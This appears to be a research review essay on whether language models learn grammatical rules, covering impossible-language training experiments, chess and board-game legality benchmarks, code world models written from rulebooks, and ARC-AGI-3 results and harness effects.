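Generative linguists also have an explanation for why people judge grammaticality in degrees. Since the 1960s, they have distinguished what speakers know about their language from how speakers use it. A grammatical sentence may seem bad because it is long, implausible or hard to remember. On this view, graded judgements come from sharp rules combined with limited memory.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't refute Weissweiler and colleagues, who accept that some constructions behave almost exactly like rules. Question formation could be one of them. In that case, the two sides disagree about how much of grammar is like question formation, and about whether the mind or the model needs explicit symbols to produce it. Testing whether output is correct can't settle the second point. Comparing rare and common words might help, because speakers who follow a strict rule should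 form questions equally well with both, once other sources of difficulty are equal.

The dispute also affects what counts as correct behaviour for a model. The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal, but the only standard for a phrase like "explain him the problem" is whether speakers accept it, and they may accept it to different degrees.

### Impossible languages

A separate objection from Chomsky and others is that language models can reveal nothing about human language because they learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones. Linguists call a language impossible if no human could learn it. A typical example has a rule that depends on counting words.

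Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this claim by altering English. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, from scratch five times on each altered version of a modest English corpus, with a different random start each time. They tracked perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, on new sentences. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

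| Change to each English sentence | Perplexity compared with the unaltered or control version |
|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | Highest of all |
| One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | Second highest |
| Fixed order within each group of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Higher, and more so for larger groups |
| Every second token first, then the rest | Slightly higher |
| Reversed, completely or from a marker onwards | Slightly higher |
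| Verb ending moved four tokens or four words later | Very slightly higher |

The random order is weak evidence because even a perfect learner would have a higher perplexity on it. A sentence of ten different tokens has about 3.6 million possible orders, and predicting a random one takes up to 2.2 extra bits per token. The fixed orders are better evidence because anyone who knows the rule can undo them, so the altered text contains exactly as much information as the original. A learner that had worked out the rule would reach the same perplexity on both texts, but GPT-2 did not.

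The languages with moved verb endings come closest to what linguists have in mind. In the control version, a marker for singular or plural directly follows the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". In the version that counts words, the marker comes four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". Kallini and colleagues measured the marker's surprisal (−log₂ of the probability that the model gives it) in its correct place. Surprisal was lowest in the control language throughout training, higher when the rule counted tokens, and highest when it counted words. All the models learned to expect the marker in roughly the right place, so the counting rules were harder for GPT-2, but it could still learn them.

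### Following agreement through the network

Kallini and colleagues also intervened in these models to see how they chose between the singular and plural markers. They ran a model on two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The boy clean" and "The boys clean". They then copied the activations for one token at one layer from the plural run into the singular run, and checked whether the model now preferred the plural marker.

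Copying worked at the subject up to about the third layer, and at the last token before the marker in later layers. The network therefore moves the subject's number to the position where it makes the prediction, and the prediction depends on that number. All three models did this, including the two that had to carry the number across four further tokens or words. The control model did it almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than the others.

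The experiment gives causal evidence that a grammatical feature controls the output, which a minimal pair cannot provide. But in the sentences tested, the subject came directly before the verb, so the main noun was also the nearest noun. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model follows the main noun or the nearest one. Repeating it with a subject like "The label on the bottles", where the two nouns differ in number, would show which one the model follows.

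### Counting compared with phrases

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the comparison of verb markers does not test what linguists claim. They claim that human languages often relate distant words through phrases and never by counting. Kallini and colleagues compared a counting rule with a rule that puts the marker right next to the verb, so the counting version may have been harder to learn only because its marker was further from the verb.

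Hunter proposes comparing two rules that both move the marker. One places it four words after the verb, and the other places it at the end of the verb's object:

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four words later | He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean it with a big S red broom |
| After the object | He clean the bookshelf S with glee | He clean it S with a big red broom |

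A model with a human-like preference should find the second rule easier. Hunter acknowledges that building such a corpus is difficult, partly because linguists disagree about what counts as the relevant phrase in some sentences. The objection applies only to the verb markers and does not affect the results for shuffled sentences.

### More languages, and conflicting results

The 2024 experiments used only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. They first repeated the English experiment on less data and got the same ranking of the altered versions. For 11 of the 12 languages, average perplexity was lower on the real language than on any of its shuffled or reversed versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference.

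Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion. They altered each of nine languages in six ways and compared each altered version with the real language. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In most comparisons, the learning curves for the real and altered languages were almost the same.

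The results differ partly because the languages were altered in different ways. One of the changes Ziv and colleagues tested swaps only the first and third words, leaving most of the sentence intact. The real language was easier than this altered version in two of nine cases, and the result was the same when they reversed whole sentences. When they swapped neighbouring words throughout, the real language was easier in eight of nine. Counting all 54 comparisons equally ignores the size of each difference. Their reported computing time also suggests that they trained only one model per data set, so chance could have decided many of the close cases.

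The choice of tokens may also matter. Kallini and colleagues shuffled GPT-2's tokens, which are often pieces of words, so the pieces of "bookshelf" could end up in three separate places. Yang and colleagues also shuffled tokens of this kind, but Ziv and colleagues used whole words, which shuffling cannot split. Some of the difficulty in the first two studies may therefore come from splitting words rather than from changing the grammar. Ziv and colleagues list the tokens among several technical differences that could explain the disagreement, but argue that a good measure of learnability should not be so sensitive to such differences.

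In both studies, perplexity didn't separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Yang and colleagues found that real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. Ziv and colleagues found that each language clustered with its own altered versions. Perplexity alone therefore can't identify an impossible language, and is informative only when researchers compare two versions of the same text.

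Yang and colleagues also tried word orders that no known language uses but that keep phrases together, such as placing the adjective before the number and the determiner. The models did not have lower perplexity on the real orders than on these, but they did better on the real orders in a separate test of generalisation.

### What a preference would show

If a model learns English faster than a rearranged version with the same information, its architecture and training must favour some property of English that the rearranged version lacks. This preference is an inductive bias, but the comparison doesn't identify the property.

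Kallini and colleagues suggest an explanation based on information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. This explains why shuffling larger groups of tokens harms learning more, and why reversing a sentence, which leaves all the distances unchanged, harms it little. It fits less well with the version that puts every second token first and the rest after, which GPT-2 learned almost as well as English even though it separates all neighbours. Locality also can't explain why Ziv and colleagues found such small differences overall.

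A preference for locality might explain, without any innate grammar, part of what real languages have in common, but it would not show that a model builds phrases or follows symbolic rules. Training can also change the bias. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) first trained models on structured artificial data, and interprets the results as a shift towards natural languages. In one set of comparisons, however, the impossible language was still easier for the models in every condition.

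Jeffrey Bowers, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), argues that models' success in learning even some impossible languages disproves the claim that they learn as people do. Evidence about people makes this argument less decisive. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned real Italian and a version with impossible rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by researchers who worked on the 2024 experiments, reports that the volunteers learned both about equally fast and well. Only the real rules, however, engaged the brain's language areas in the usual way. Hunter suggests that people may learn counting rules with mental abilities other than those for language, as they would solve a puzzle.

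People can therefore learn at least some impossible rules when they set out to, so a model's success with the same rules is weak evidence that it learns differently from people. Measuring how much harder these rules are than comparable phrase-based rules, for both people and models, is more informative. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes a research programme of this kind, in which researchers adjust a model's design until it better separates possible from impossible languages. Nearly all the training experiments so far used GPT-2 small, and the results may depend on scale. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that large models can master impossible languages.

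## General-purpose language models and unfamiliar games

Most of the models described so far trained on a single game or language and could only continue its sequences. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT also train on rulebooks and discussions of games, so they may be able to state a rule, obey it throughout a long game, infer it from play when nobody has explained it, or write it as a working program.

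A model's ability to play a game can differ from its ability to describe the rules. Othello-GPT follows the rules of Othello almost perfectly but cannot state them, because its only tokens are the squares of the board. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a description of backgammon to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, and it wrote a program that reproduced the game almost perfectly. But when Gemini had to choose moves itself, it forfeited all 200 games against an opponent that used that program.

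### Legal moves in chess

In 2023, people noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, could play competent chess when given the record of a game to continue. It received only the moves and had to work out the position from them, as did the models Toshniwal and colleagues trained. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) caution in *LLM CHESS* that early reports of surprising skill often relied on a few models, fixed game records or idealised prompts.

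Chat models of that period did worse. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), GPT-3.5-turbo was among the models that broke the rules of Connect Four and chess most often, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, never broke them. Illegal moves became more common as the games became more complex, and no model lost a game of tic-tac-toe because of them.

Kolasani and colleagues had each model play Black in 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, the model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It did not receive the earlier moves. It lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid reply or went ten rounds of conversation without moving. Models trained to reason at length lost 24.4% of their games in these ways, compared with 71.9% for other models. These averages exclude the models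 that scored nothing, which lost every game through such failures.

Many of these failures had little to do with chess. Of the errors that Kolasani and colleagues counted, 62.1% were replies without a recognisable action and 37.9% were illegal moves. Some models made illegal moves even when given the list of legal ones, which shows that they failed to use the list but reveals little about whether they know how the pieces move.

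Two reasoning models also played with different information. The score counts a win as 100 and a draw as 50, averaged over 30 games:

| Information available | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board drawn with chess symbols and list of legal moves, both on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board in FEN notation and list of legal moves, both on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN notation on request, no list | 36.7 | 86.7 |
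| Board and list both in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |

With the board shown in FEN both times, o4-mini's score fell by about eight points without the list of legal moves, which could be chance in so few games. Grok 3 Mini's score fell by 27 points. So o4-mini could usually find legal moves from the board without the list, although the models could try again after an illegal move. The main text of the paper reports that o4-mini improved without the list, but that comparison also changed the board notation, which affected o4-mini's score more than the list did.

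Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count errors differently. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), for example, counts an answer with no readable move as an illegal move, while Kolasani and colleagues count the two separately.

Averages can also hide errors that cluster in particular situations. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models the rules of the board game Ludo in text and asked them for single moves. The share of illegal moves ranged from less than 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku to about 40% for the small model Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen-Plus made only 4% of its moves illegally overall, but 43% when the dice roll would have carried a piece past the finish. Even the weakest model made no illegal moves in three kinds of position where it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out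 a new piece and moving an existing one.

### Turning rules into a program

Lehrach and colleagues wanted to avoid illegal moves by having the model write the rules as code. They call the result a code world model. For each game, their method works as follows:

1. Play five games with random moves, and record the state, the legal moves and the rewards at each step.
2. Give Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in ordinary language together with these records. Ask it for Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and determine the result.
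3. Turn each recorded step into tests that compare the program's output with the record.
4. Send the error messages from failed tests back to the model and ask for a corrected program. Repeat until the program passes every test or the model has made 500 attempts.

The program only simulates the game. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, chooses each move after using the program to try out 1,000 possible continuations. In games with hidden cards or moves, the model also writes a function that guesses what could have happened, given what the player has seen.

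Lehrach and colleagues used ten games, four of which they invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. One of the four is a kind of chess on a 5×5 board, with unfamiliar pieces and a "general" in place of the king. To check that the programs had not merely fitted the five recorded matches, the researchers tested them on 10,000 steps from other matches. The search method then used these programs to play 200 matches of each game against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Gemini had the same rules and sample matches, but no list of legal moves.

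| Game | Program's accuracy on other games | Program's wins / losses / draws | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200 / 0 / 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 / 0 / 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 / 0 / 195 | 0 |
| 6×6 tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182 / 17 / 1 | 0 |
| 5×5 chess (new) | 100% | 200 / 0 / 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 100% | 166 / 26 / 8 | 16 |
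| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 98% | 68 / 118 / 14 | 16 |

The other three games (bargaining, Leduc poker and gin rummy) have scores instead of simple wins. Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method matched or beat direct play in all of the ten games except Hand of War.

The forfeits exaggerate the gap between Gemini's ability to translate rules and its ability to follow them. A single illegal move forfeited the game, so if Gemini had to make 20 moves per game and each had an 86% chance of being legal, it would forfeit about 95% of its games. Exceptions and time-outs also counted as forfeits. In a separate test of 5×5 chess against a different kind of opponent, Gemini forfeited 90 of 100 games when it moved second and only five when it moved first. Ignorance of the rules would not obviously produce that difference, and Lehrach and colleagues do not explain it.

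In backgammon, the notation may also be part of the problem. The board always lists the points in the same order, but each player names moves using their own numbering. A model that plays directly has to convert between the two at every move, and can name the wrong piece even if it understands the rules. A model that writes a program to play has to get the conversion right only once, and the tests catch mistakes.

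Code also fails when the model translates the rules incorrectly. Gin rummy has a complicated scoring procedure, and after 500 attempts Gemini's programs were still less than 80% accurate. The search method using these programs did well against Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. That search method also forfeited 94% of its games when it played the same method using the real rules.

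A much smaller error may have affected the results in backgammon. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither Gemini's programs nor the real rules gave a clear advantage in any game with full information. But in their detailed results, the search method won only 15 of 200 backgammon games when it used Gemini's program and its opponent used the real rules. The cause is unclear, but the program may have been wrong in a few rare situations that often decide the game.

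### A rule that random games rarely reveal

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) deliberately created a situation like this by adding a tiebreak to 5×5 chess. The tiebreak uses the players' remaining pieces to decide games that reach the move limit. It decided only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of the games between players that searched ahead.

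A program without the tiebreak could pass every test on sampled games, and it was right about more than 98% of the states that a search visited. But a player who relied on it scored only 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had them. The expected harm from testing on N random games is

harm = c × (1 − r)^N

where r is the share of random games in which the rule matters, and c is the cost of playing without it. Here c is about 9 percentage points and r is 0.025. Five sample games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss the rule 88% of the time, for an expected loss of 8 points. A hundred games would miss it only 8% of the time, and the expected loss would be less than one point.

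More examples help only if the model can learn the rule from them. When Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written rules, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version translated the rules they were given but did not infer the tiebreak, even from examples chosen to show it. This preprint covers one family of models and a few games, so it does not establish a general limit.

### Games without instructions

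*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that tests whether a system can infer rules by playing. Each game takes place on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but is not told what these do or how to win. In the original test, the instructions to the model began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

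The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that every person can solve them all.

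The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first one as efficiently as a good human player gives 6.7% for the game.

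In April, the foundation revised its scores for the March 2026 release. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, the same as a model that finished only the first level of every game and took nearly four times as many actions as the human player. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, which fits Aguilar Martín's finding that the model did not infer a missing rule. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another.

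A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its actions. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations with OpenAI's own method. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these features had a large effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between the two models is on the standard harness, where they scored 62.7% and 7.8%.

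Astra's scores also varied with the amount of reasoning it could do before each action:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, the amount of new reasoning made almost no difference. This suggests that on the standard harness Astra often failed because it lost track of what it had already worked out, rather than because the rules were too hard to discover.

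### What success on ARC-AGI-3 shows

Guessing cannot explain Astra's results. The designers checked that a player pressing keys at random did not get past any level after the first, even in a million steps. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It must have learned from little experience how most of the games work, at least well enough to win them.

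Astra's notes are more direct evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player is carrying anything. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for fighting guards and for the routes patrols take, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

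However, a player can win without knowing all the rules. If a rule never matters on the route a player takes, the score is the same whether or not the player has inferred it. A stricter test would have the model predict, after winning, the results of actions it had never tried. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can infer rules from noisy observations or in situations with no clear goal.

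Practice on similar games might explain part of the improvement. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. On one of them, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt did not mention it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tests models on private games that it designed to differ from the public ones, which makes memorised solutions unlikely. A model could still have learned general strategies from many games of the same type, which is a narrower ability than working out any unfamiliar set of rules.

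Before Astra, researchers at Duke built a harness tailored to particular games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The model could evidently solve the first game once it had a suitable strategy, but the strategy did not transfer to the second.

### Rules in weights, in text and in code

A correct program avoids several weaknesses of trained networks. It stores the board exactly, so it does not lose track of a piece during a long game. It checks every row with the same lines of code, whereas Othello-GPT seems to have separate neurons for captures in different places. It handles positions that never occur in human games as easily as ordinary ones. A person can also read the code and correct a rule without retraining anything.

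Text is more useful for recording the state of the game, as Astra's notes do, than for stating the rules, because the model still has to apply the rules at every move. The Ludo models were given the rules and still made mistakes in particular situations. Similarly, small transformers could compute the parity of longer strings once they wrote down the result after each bit.

Code also lets small models play games they might otherwise handle badly. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. The model represents the game as variables, runs code to choose an action and then checks what happened.

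The drawback of a program is that a missing rule causes an error every time the rule applies, while a network that has learned a rule imperfectly may still be right most of the time. Testing doesn't always expose the omission. Aguilar Martín had a model write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board from the players, but left out the rule about what is hidden. The program computed every move correctly, so it passed the usual tests, but it showed players the right view of the board in only 2% of cases.

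Choosing test cases more carefully helps find errors in programs, just as Balogh and Jelasity's steering opponent exposed errors in chess networks that ordinary games did not reveal. In a small game with hidden information, Aguilar Martín altered a program by hand so that it passed 2,000 random test games but lost every real one. Replacing just one of the test games with a game by a competent player revealed the error, as did a systematic search that examined only 17 possible positions.

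Both checks need a correct version of the game for comparison, which anyone can supply for chess. But a player who has to discover the rules can check a program only by continuing to play, and may not encounter a rare rule until it decides a game.
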